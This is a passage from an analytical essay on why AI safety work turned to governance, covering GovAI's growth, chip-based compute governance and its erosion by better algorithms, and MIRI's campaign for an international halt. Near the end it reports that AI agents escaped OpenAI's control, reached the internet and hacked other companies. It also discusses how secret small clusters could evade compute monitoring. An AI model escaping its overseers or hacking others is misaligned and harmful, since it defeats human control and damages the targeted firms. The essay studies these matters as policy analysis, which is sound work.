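|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Almost a dozen | – | – |
| 2020 | 9 core researchers and 21 affiliates | – | – |
| 2021 | – | Fewer than 100 | – |
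| 2023 | About 20 full-time staff at the end of the year | 670 | – |
| 2024 | 30 full-time staff at the end of the year | 9,700 | $6.07 million |
| 2025 | 40 full-time staff at the end of the year | 18,000 | $11.9 million |

GovAI reported that applications grew more than 100-fold in the three years to 2024, which implies that there were fewer than 97 in 2021. They rose about sevenfold or more between 2021 and 2023, then more than 14-fold in 2024, so the largest jump came more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

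Applications measure interest in the field and overstate its growth. GovAI took 36 fellows in 2024, 50% more than in 2023, while applications multiplied. In 2025 it took either 74 or 81, as its own counts differ. Staff numbers grew more steadily, and the later totals include visiting researchers and operations staff. GovAI had nine core researchers in 2020, and its research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025. If those counts cover similar jobs, most of the growth in its permanent research staff came more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

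Even so, the field grew a lot. In 2025, GovAI spent slightly more than CSET's founding grant provided per year on average, and GovAI was by then one of many organisations in the field. How much ChatGPT contributed to this growth is a separate question from why the field began.

### What the founders left out

The dates alone do not rule out the expectation of a gradual takeoff as a cause. Hanson's arguments were well known before the Yale group formed, and CSET opened a year after Christiano's essay, which Dafoe had cited in the 2018 agenda. People at both organisations could have expected a gradual takeoff without giving it as their reason.

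The absence of a motive from a long account is stronger evidence against it than its absence from a short summary. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that gradual takeoff was a founder's main reason. A long account of the founder's motives might mention it 80 percent of the time if it was the main reason and 30 percent of the time if it was not, so finding no mention would lower the probability to 22 percent. For a short summary of a talk, the figures might be 20 and 10 percent, and finding no mention would lower the probability only to 47 percent. These numbers are guesses, but they show why Muehlhauser's long explanation of Open Philanthropy's priorities is stronger evidence than the summaries of Dafoe's early talks.

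Dafoe's agenda is better evidence than either, because it discusses takeoff and leaves the question open. He knew the arguments on both sides and still thought governance research was urgent, because of the size of the possible changes, the danger of a race and the lack of people working on the problem. Ben Garfinkel, who now leads GovAI, gave a similar account of its founding in the 2025 report. He wrote that the most impressive systems were then still playing Go and Atari games, and that GovAI began from the speculative premise that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades. He was recalling events from about ten years earlier, but his account agrees with what the founders wrote at the time.

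Belief in a gradual takeoff may still have influenced people who joined the field later, or shifted attention from laboratories towards governments. Dafoe's 2020 essay shows how this could have happened. Showing that it did happen would require examples of people who changed jobs or grants after changing their minds about takeoff, and these founding documents contain none.

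## Control of computing power as a newly recognised policy lever

The founders of AI governance had reasons to involve governments, but in 2018 a sympathetic official would have struggled to say what to regulate. Software crosses borders in seconds, and researchers can work almost anywhere. Chips are easier to regulate, because advanced AI needs thousands of them, only a few firms can make them, and customs officers can stop a shipment. Compute governance, which uses control over chips and large data centres to monitor or restrict AI development, gave governments something physical to act on.

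### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), by 19 researchers from OpenAI, GovAI and several universities, gives the fullest account of the idea. It starts with how much compute matters. Between 2010 and 2023, the training compute of notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold. Over the same period, the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, a 40- to 90-fold gain, so the rest of the growth came from companies spending more.

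Large training runs are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The buildings can be as large as several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a power supply. Only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. But some data centres could be underground or inside other industrial sites, and satellite images don't show what the chips are doing, so a regulator needs the owner's records to find out.

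Governments and owners can also deny access to chips. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and two users cannot use the same computing power at once. Data and algorithms lack these properties, since anyone who has downloaded a paper can easily copy it. Sastry and colleagues cite as an example the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed and memory. Talent is much harder to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what governments may do to control it.

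Finally, supply depends on very few firms. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. A few governments can therefore influence almost every AI developer by regulating these suppliers.

### Monitoring, steering and enforcement

Governments can use chips to monitor AI development, for example by requiring developers and cloud companies to report large training runs, or by keeping an international register of chips. They can also influence who has access to computing power. They could give safety researchers cheap computing time, deny chips to a rival country or slow the whole field down. Chips can also help them enforce rules. Manufacturers could limit how many chips work together, or build in a lock so that a risky training run needs the consent of several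 parties. Sastry and colleagues disagreed among themselves about which of these measures, if any, would be desirable. They warned that poorly designed controls could expose private data and trade secrets or concentrate power, and recommended exempting small-scale computing.

Monitoring is the most developed of these uses. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way for governments to check that nobody uses large numbers of AI chips to break an agreed rule on training. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It has three parts:

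- Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.
- The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors check that repeating the run would produce the weights in the snapshots.
- Chip-producing countries track every chip they sell, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

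Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If a snapshot from any one of those 1,000 would expose the run, inspectors who check 300 random chips have a 95 percent chance of catching the company.

Shavit compared the problem to inspecting uranium enrichment, where the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material and inspectors have to tell which. His design still had unsolved technical problems, and companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features. The scheme also cannot stop people from copying a dangerous model once somebody has trained it, and it works only as long as the most dangerous models need large training runs.

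### From an observation to export controls

*AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Later data put the doubling time closer to six months. Also in 2018, Tim Hwang was among the first to argue that control over computing power would shape AI's effects on society.

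CSET, the Georgetown centre, advised governments on using control of computing power as a policy lever. In 2020 its researcher Ben Buchanan described AI as a triad of data, algorithms and compute, and his colleagues mapped the chip supply chain to find the steps that the United States and its allies controlled. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, took a White House post on technology and national security in March 2021, 19 months before the first major chip export controls. CSET's research could plausibly have influenced the controls through him, but the government had its own reasons for imposing them.

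- October 2022: the United States restricts sales of high-performance chips to China, partly out of concern about weapons and human rights abuses.
- October 2023: Biden's executive order sets its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations.
- August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force, with extra duties for general-purpose models above 10^25 operations.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also covers the weights of some models. According to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, it uses a 10^26 threshold to identify those models.
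- May 2025: the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the American export agency stops presuming that it will refuse sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, and begins to review them case by case.
- November 2026: a new rule covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

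The November rule closed a large gap. For four years after the first controls, a Chinese company that could not import the best American chips could rent them in a data centre abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also adds licence requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. It formally cancels most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights.

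The Bureau of Industry and Security says the aim is to protect American national security (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). None of the export controls limits what an American company may train, but they could still help safety indirectly. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and argues that it therefore has a large enough lead to slow its most advanced AI development. But a government could also use that lead to go faster, and the H200 decision shows how quickly it can loosen the controls that protect the lead.

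### One belief behind two conclusions

If AI progress depends on ever larger training runs, takeoff is more likely to be gradual and is easier to govern. Davidson's model bases the length of takeoff on the time needed to cross a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute. If developers crossed it through larger training runs alone, with compute doubling every six months, they would need almost seven years, during which they would be visibly buying chips and building power plants. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed sixfold a year, they would need about three years. If a brilliant idea could replace the chips altogether, as in Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI built in a basement, takeoff could be sudden, with no chip purchases or power plants for officials to inspect.

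Expecting a gradual takeoff and favouring policy work could therefore be correlated without one causing the other. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of AI safety strategists believe progress depends on scale. Of these, 70 percent expect a gradual takeoff and 60 percent favour policy work, while among the rest the figures are 30 and 20 percent. Within each group, views on takeoff have no effect on views about policy. A survey would still find that 48 percent of those who expect a gradual takeoff favour policy work, compared with 32 percent of the others, so it would not settle what caused the shift towards governance.

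Scale also doesn't guarantee a gradual takeoff. A compute overhang could make takeoff sudden, as OpenAI argued, though a government could still find the chips easily.

People could also value control over chips regardless of their views on takeoff. Shavit wanted his scheme mainly because criminals might use AI for hacking and because companies or countries in a race might skimp on testing, and neither reason depends on how long takeoff lasts. Control over chips may even be more useful to someone who expects a fast takeoff, because a limit on training can take effect before takeoff begins and doesn't require officials to react during it. MIRI, the main organisation holding the fast-takeoff view, later proposed a treaty based on controlling chips.

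Judging by the dates, control of computing power probably did more to shape what people worked on after they entered policy than to bring them in. Researchers knew about it from 2018 and CSET had studied it in detail by 2021, but AI safety's large shift towards governance came in 2023. Sastry and colleagues published their account only in February 2024. Control of computing power also answered an old objection to policy work, that governments had no practical way to restrain AI, and this may have persuaded some people who already thought restraint desirable.

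### Better algorithms weaken the controls

A training threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3×10^24 in two years. The operations required would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after 15 months, or after 25 months if algorithms improved only threefold a year.

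The table shows how sixfold progress reduces the number of chips needed for a training run. It assumes the run takes about five months on H100s that each perform 4×10^14 useful operations a second. It leaves out improvements in the chips themselves, which would lower the later numbers further.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s needed | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
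| 0 | 10^26 | 20,000 | 25 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | 3,300 | 4 megawatts |
| 2 | 3×10^24 | 560 | 0.7 megawatts |
| 3 | 5×10^23 | 90 | 0.1 megawatts |

Most of the advantages that make chips governable erode as clusters shrink. Inspectors can find a 25-megawatt cluster much more easily than one that fits in an ordinary office building. Even the new American rule on remote access would not cover a cluster of 560 chips. Its threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

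The calculation probably overstates what a small, secret project could do, because it assumes the project knows the latest methods and that they work as well on a small scale. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a method makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient, but a run of 10^20 operations only 10 percent more efficient. Some of the measured progress may therefore help only companies that already have huge clusters.

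Some dangerous systems have never needed much compute, so a limit on large training runs would not cover them even at the start. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of specialised AI for military use.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

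Biden's executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model. In 2023 no publicly known model had reached it. Officials chose the threshold to cover the next generation of systems, but three years later a leading developer was advancing the frontier with models trained using less computing power than that.

The LessWrong user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) thought this was very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One of them, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If small clusters are large enough, publishing the advances helps anyone hiding a small cluster. Someone replying to the post inferred that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed,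 and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

A less gloomy reply was that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest, such as Claude Fable, may well have used more computing power. If Fable 5 took 3×10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. That is a fair defence of monitoring for now, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same ability would take less than 10^25 operations about 15 months later.

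Anthropic's spending supports Kaplan's view that compute still matters. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to You's data analysis for Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending. Most of the money must therefore go on other things, such as serving customers, testing ideas and running the company's own AI researchers. The thresholds don't cover these uses because they measure only a single training run.

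### Other ways to use the lever

Governments could lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. To keep covering models of the same ability, a threshold would have to fall about sixfold a year, which would bring in more and more developers. Even the EU's fixed threshold will cover between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028, according to Kumar and Manning. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Raising them makes sense if the main worry is the newest and least understood systems. But if a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, stays dangerous however old it is, there is a case for lowering them.

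Lower thresholds also meet political resistance. After Amodei called for federal AI safety legislation in late November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations could burden smaller developers and favour richer laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the threshold was about 100 times lower than the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's statement four days later undercut that comparison, since it indicated that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times the threshold, and might not have exceeded it at all. The concern about smaller developers still has some force, though it depends on how much the law requires of them.

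A threshold that is somewhat out of date would do less harm if crossing it only brought a model to the regulator's attention, although a model below it would still escape notice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends this use. Developers would notify the regulator and test the model, and any further measures would depend on the results.

Another reply is to regulate companies instead of models. SB 53 does this in part, because its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model above 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A law could drop the first condition and rely on revenue or spending alone. Companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing are easy to identify, and such a law would also cover systems they use internally and never sell. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories together probably use less than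 half of the world's AI compute. A law that covered only those laboratories would leave out the owners of the rest, some of whom could start a large training run.

The most ambitious proposals would limit how much compute companies use for research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose, publish the totals and have an independent auditor check them. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute to make AI more capable and only 19 percent to serve customers. They would cap the share used to make AI more capable, for instance at 15 percent, and let the company use the remaining chips for customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

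A formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, used in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), gives a rough estimate of the cap's effect. It makes the speed of software progress proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If labour stays the same and research's share of compute falls from 64 to 15 percent, progress slows to about 52 percent of its former speed. But the cap would also cover the chips that automated researchers run on. If they did all the research and their labour fell in proportion to compute, progress would slow to 23 percent of its former speed. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains more of Anthropic's recent acceleration than METR allowed. If so, such limits would be more effective.

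In the earlier model, an extra year could raise an unprepared government's chance of acting in time from 60 to 80 percent. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

It is hard to decide which work counts as making AI more capable, and companies would have a strong incentive to relabel such work as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much than too little, but would leave out activities that use few chips. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would also restrict safety research and the public's access to AI. Larsen and Dean say they have no precise definition either.

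Companies have begun to supply some of the necessary information. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it divides its compute and said it would let outside evaluators monitor such figures. This disclosure is voluntary and does not restrain Anthropic's competitors, but it makes a compulsory rule easier to write.

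A different proposal would limit the results of training instead of the compute used. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss does not become easier to evade when pretraining algorithms improve. But later training can add a lot of ability without changing the pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and so create new safety risks. He preferred to combine tests of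 finished models with measures of how well they evade monitoring and how much of the research is done by AI.

Governments can also limit the compute available for running models. One copy of a stolen model might need only a few dozen chips, so no chip control can stop every misuse. But running millions of copies as researchers, hackers or soldiers takes large data centres, however cheap the training was. The American rule on remote access already partly does this, because it counts the capacity of the chips a customer can use, whether for training or for running models. Such limits would stay effective longer than training thresholds, though better algorithms also reduce the number of chips each copy needs.

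## MIRI's move to public communication and a call for an international halt

MIRI is the hardest case for the claim that belief in a gradual takeoff turned AI safety towards governance. Its co-founder, Yudkowsky, was the main proponent of a fast, local takeoff, and for most of its history the institute worked on technical problems and had little to do with governments. It now campaigns for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. This change would be the best example of the claim if MIRI had come to expect a gradual takeoff, but otherwise it shows that something else can turn a technical institute to politics.

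### From research to TIME magazine

MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a new research programme that relied more on engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, wrote that this programme had "largely failed", as MIRI recalled in its 2024 strategy update.

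After the failure, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting some smaller projects and arguing with other people in the field, rather than turning to policymakers in Washington. MIRI later told its donors that its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

Yudkowsky's public writing grew bleaker in these years. In late 2021 he called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way that hard work alone could fix it. On 1 April 2022 he announced, supposedly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the announcement's opening, where he calls it obvious that humanity will not solve alignment "or even try very hard", a belief that gives someone little reason to lobby a legislature.

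Yudkowsky then reached a larger audience through an interview on the podcast Bankless in February 2023 and his article in TIME in March. The article called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, under an enforceable international agreement. The Decoder reports that he has also called for military strikes on rogue data centres. The TIME article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing, according to Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter.

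Late that year Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, was one of sixteen people at a Senate forum on the risks of AI. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking each person how likely AI was to lead to a doomsday scenario. In his *Written statement*, dated 29 November, Bourgon (2023) still described MIRI as an institute that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. Within a few weeks, MIRI announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communication over research.

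### The reasons MIRI gave

In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI gave two main reasons for the change. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and it had gained some hope of persuading governments and the public.

The update attributed both to events in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected, which made it more plausible that developers could build world-destroying AGI with few or no further algorithmic advances. The public and policymakers were also more receptive to arguments about extinction than MIRI had expected. Well-known AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spoken out, and the heads of the leading companies had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The update did not cite acceptance of a gradual takeoff as a reason.

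MIRI called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but chose them because every other plan it knew looked worse. To use invented numbers, suppose MIRI had once given technical research a 5 percent chance of preventing catastrophe and policy a 0.5 percent chance. Research would remain the better option if its own chance fell to 1 percent, or if policy's rose to 2 percent. Policy comes out ahead only if both estimates change. The history fits this pattern, since MIRI lost faith in its main research programme in 2020 but turned to policy only after the public's response in 2023.

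That response contradicted what Yudkowsky had expected in his fire-alarm essay, that people would hold back their alarm. By 2023, non-specialists were hearing the argument for the first time and often reacting sensibly. Senators' staff were taking notes on the probability of doom. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

MIRI's staff had also come to expect AGI soon. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median estimate of the time until AGI was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most answers were below ten years, but one researcher said 52. The poll did not cover takeoff speed.

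One MIRI staff member dissented in the update's notes. They agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought its greater strength in the longer run was research. They thought MIRI should aim that research at regulation, for instance by working out how a safety standard could use measurements correctly. They also expected technical arguments to scientific advisers and laboratory leaders to achieve more than philosophical arguments to the public, and did not expect much regulatory success within three years. A reader of the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical work.

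The dissenter partly prevailed, and in 2024 MIRI set up a technical governance team, initially of two people, to study the details of regulation and advise policymakers. MIRI also began 2024 with two people working on communications, one of whom had largely done the job alone since 2014.

### A halt, or at least an off switch

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy whose stated aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI feared that normal politics would weaken any such law into a useless compromise. It concluded that policymakers would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI therefore rejected advice to be diplomatic and sought to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it. It argued that other groups already gave a milder version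 of the message, although many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI.

MIRI also makes a smaller request, for an "off switch". Governments and laboratories would set up the international controls on computing power and the procedures needed to stop any dangerous AI project, so that they could halt development if they later decided to. This resembles the advance preparation that Winter and Bullock recommend, but it serves a single drastic purpose. In the simple model of window and lag, an off switch would shorten the lag from years to perhaps weeks.

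But an off switch helps only if somebody sees the danger in time and decides to use it. Of MIRI's two requests, the off switch depends more on a gradual takeoff, because a halt could begin before takeoff. MIRI's strategy gives a reason to doubt that governments would use the switch in time. MIRI declined to build demonstrations of frightening AI because it thought the most worrying abilities "can't really be shown in a demo" until it is too late.

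MIRI's governance team then worked out what a halt would involve. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares several futures, including one with light regulation, one in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects, and one in which they build an off switch and halt. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except the halt. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

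The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model and about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025.

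To check compliance, member states would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. They would use sales records, intelligence, power consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblower reports. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier calculation, together they would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. A single cluster this small therefore could not break the ban quickly unless algorithms improved.

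But algorithms improve, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. The table shows how long those 16 chips would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10^24 operations today, assuming new methods work as well on small clusters as on large ones.

| Further years of algorithmic progress | If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year | If they become 6 times as efficient each year |
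|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 20 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 50 days |
| 3 | 2 months | 8 days |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate. They also worry about sudden jumps, since one invention, the transformer architecture behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. If such research continued in secret, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues call undesirable even if it were possible.

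Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. The draft relies on the fact that few people can do the work, probably thousands or tens of thousands, so governments could interview them and encourage them to report violations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

Events have weakened this part of the plan. The draft aims to stop AI development before any system can substantially automate AI research, and warns that after that point governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. A year later METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Interviewing researchers does little good if copies of an existing model can do the research. A treaty negotiated now would probably need the more intrusive controls that Scher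 and colleagues hoped to avoid.

Enforcement would start with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, countries could disrupt a project by other means. Scher and colleagues insist on worldwide enforcement because they estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. They concede that their plan gives up the American lead in AI, could expose secrets during inspections and could help authoritarian governments, though they think an uncontrolled race is more likely to help those governments.

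The halt could last for decades. Governments would lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years and agreed on methods that work. Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and leave alignment to people whose intelligence has been raised by some other technology, such as copying human brains into computers. Critics of the 2024 update pointed out that this technology might be decades away.

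Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a treaty does not exist, and propose building up to one in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could be a first stage, although it imposes no limits.

### Two years of campaigning

On 16 September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for general readers. It argues that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book became a bestseller, and in January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares report that various Washington officials agreed with them but could not solve the problem without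 many more officials in America and abroad.

The change of strategy was financially risky because MIRI had reserves for about two years at the end of 2024 and did not know whether donors who had paid for alignment research would pay for political work. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its next appeal raised $3.4 million, just over half of its $6 million goal but the most in its history. Together with later gifts, this roughly tripled its reserves. This money came after the change of strategy, so the hope of larger donations is at most a weak explanation for the change.

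By then MIRI was spending more time with policymakers in Washington, and in late 2025 Bourgon testified to Canada's House of Commons, according to its newsletter (MIRI, 2025). In the first half of 2026 MIRI published a plain-language summary of the draft treaty and an article in The Hill calling on the American government to lead a global halt. It also started AI StopWatch, a daily news service. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explains that the service covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will listen to its longer-term warnings. This approach is softer than the one MIRI described in 2024, and it suits a public that worries more about immediate harms.

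Incidents involving AI systems over the summer strengthened the case for a halt more than any campaign had. In an anniversary post that shares the book's title, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that AI agents escaped OpenAI's control in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and an investigation in August found that the incident was worse than the company had first implied. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

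That month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, and more than a thousand AI company employees and some company heads called for a possible slowdown. MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. Soares (2026) urged readers in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* to act on the warning signs at once. Four years earlier he had argued that warning shots probably wouldn't change much. He may still think so, since he could use a warning in his campaign without expecting governments to heed it.

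In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with a video meant for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, rcc (2026) liked the idea but objected that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone. rcc added that viewers might confuse the term with the Trump administration's name for AI, and that the video makes people feel that extinction is bad, which they already believed. Another reader thought the video was fine, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone.

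### Whether the demands require a fast takeoff

MIRI still expects superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point to the game of Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. They expect something similar for general ability, and say the pace of AI has caught governments and voters "flat-footed". Scher and colleagues, who are a little less definite, think AI that does AI research might produce far superhuman systems within "months or a few years". The upper end of that range would count as gradual.

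In the comments on *The Problem*, Buck Shlegeris objected to the claim that takeoff would probably be quite fast, and said this question explained much of his disagreement with MIRI. He understood Yudkowsky to believe that humanity would be lost even with a ten-year pause in which it could use AGI to work on aligning superintelligence, and he disagreed. He thought changes at AI companies could reduce the risk substantially without much help from governments, and he would ask governments for different things than MIRI did. He did not object to blunt public argument as such, and said his own would resemble that of the *AI 2027* group.

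A reader who mostly sided with MIRI answered that even if events went as Shlegeris expected, the chance of everyone dying was above 50 percent, so governments needed to start preparing now either way. This reader was about 60 percent confident that alignment requires many years of difficult philosophical work that people can only partly hand over to AI. Putting the probability of that below 15 percent seemed crazy to this reader, and even 15 percent was enough to make an indefinite pause "basically necessary". Another reader thought a thousand years of careful research would be a natural investment with so much at stake.

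Shlegeris replied that a pause could be a good idea without being necessary. If there is a 15 percent chance that alignment needs decades, one more person may do the most good by preparing for the other 85 percent. Suppose the same effort could raise the chance of a decades-long halt by one percentage point, or of some more modest measure by five. The halt works however hard alignment is, while the modest measure works only if alignment is fairly easy. At 15 percent, the modest measure therefore adds 4.25 points to the chance of success, compared with one point for the halt. Even at the reader's 60 percent, it adds two. But if the effort would raise the chance of the modest measure by only two points instead of five, it adds 0.8 points at 60 percent, and the halt is the better choice. So the two sides could agree about takeoff and still disagree about strategy, because they differ on what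 is politically achievable.

MIRI's case for a halt does not strictly depend on a fast takeoff. If alignment takes thirty years, a five-year takeoff is as fatal as a five-week one, and a halt is the remedy for both. Takeoff speed matters more to when a halt must begin. In a gradual takeoff, governments could let AI develop further, learn from weaker systems and stop closer to the dangerous level, so they would give up less. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that chips and secret facilities will spread in the meantime. Both points hold at any takeoff speed, though a gradual takeoff would make a late halt less reckless.

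### Belief or events

On one reading, MIRI's shift is evidence against the idea that belief in gradual takeoff caused the turn to governance. MIRI explained its reasons in detail without mentioning slower takeoff, and its 2025 publications still predict a quick transition to superintelligence. Its explanation may be incomplete, but it had no obvious reason to hide a belief in slower takeoff. It admitted that its research had failed and that the public had surprised it, both more embarrassing than revising a forecast.

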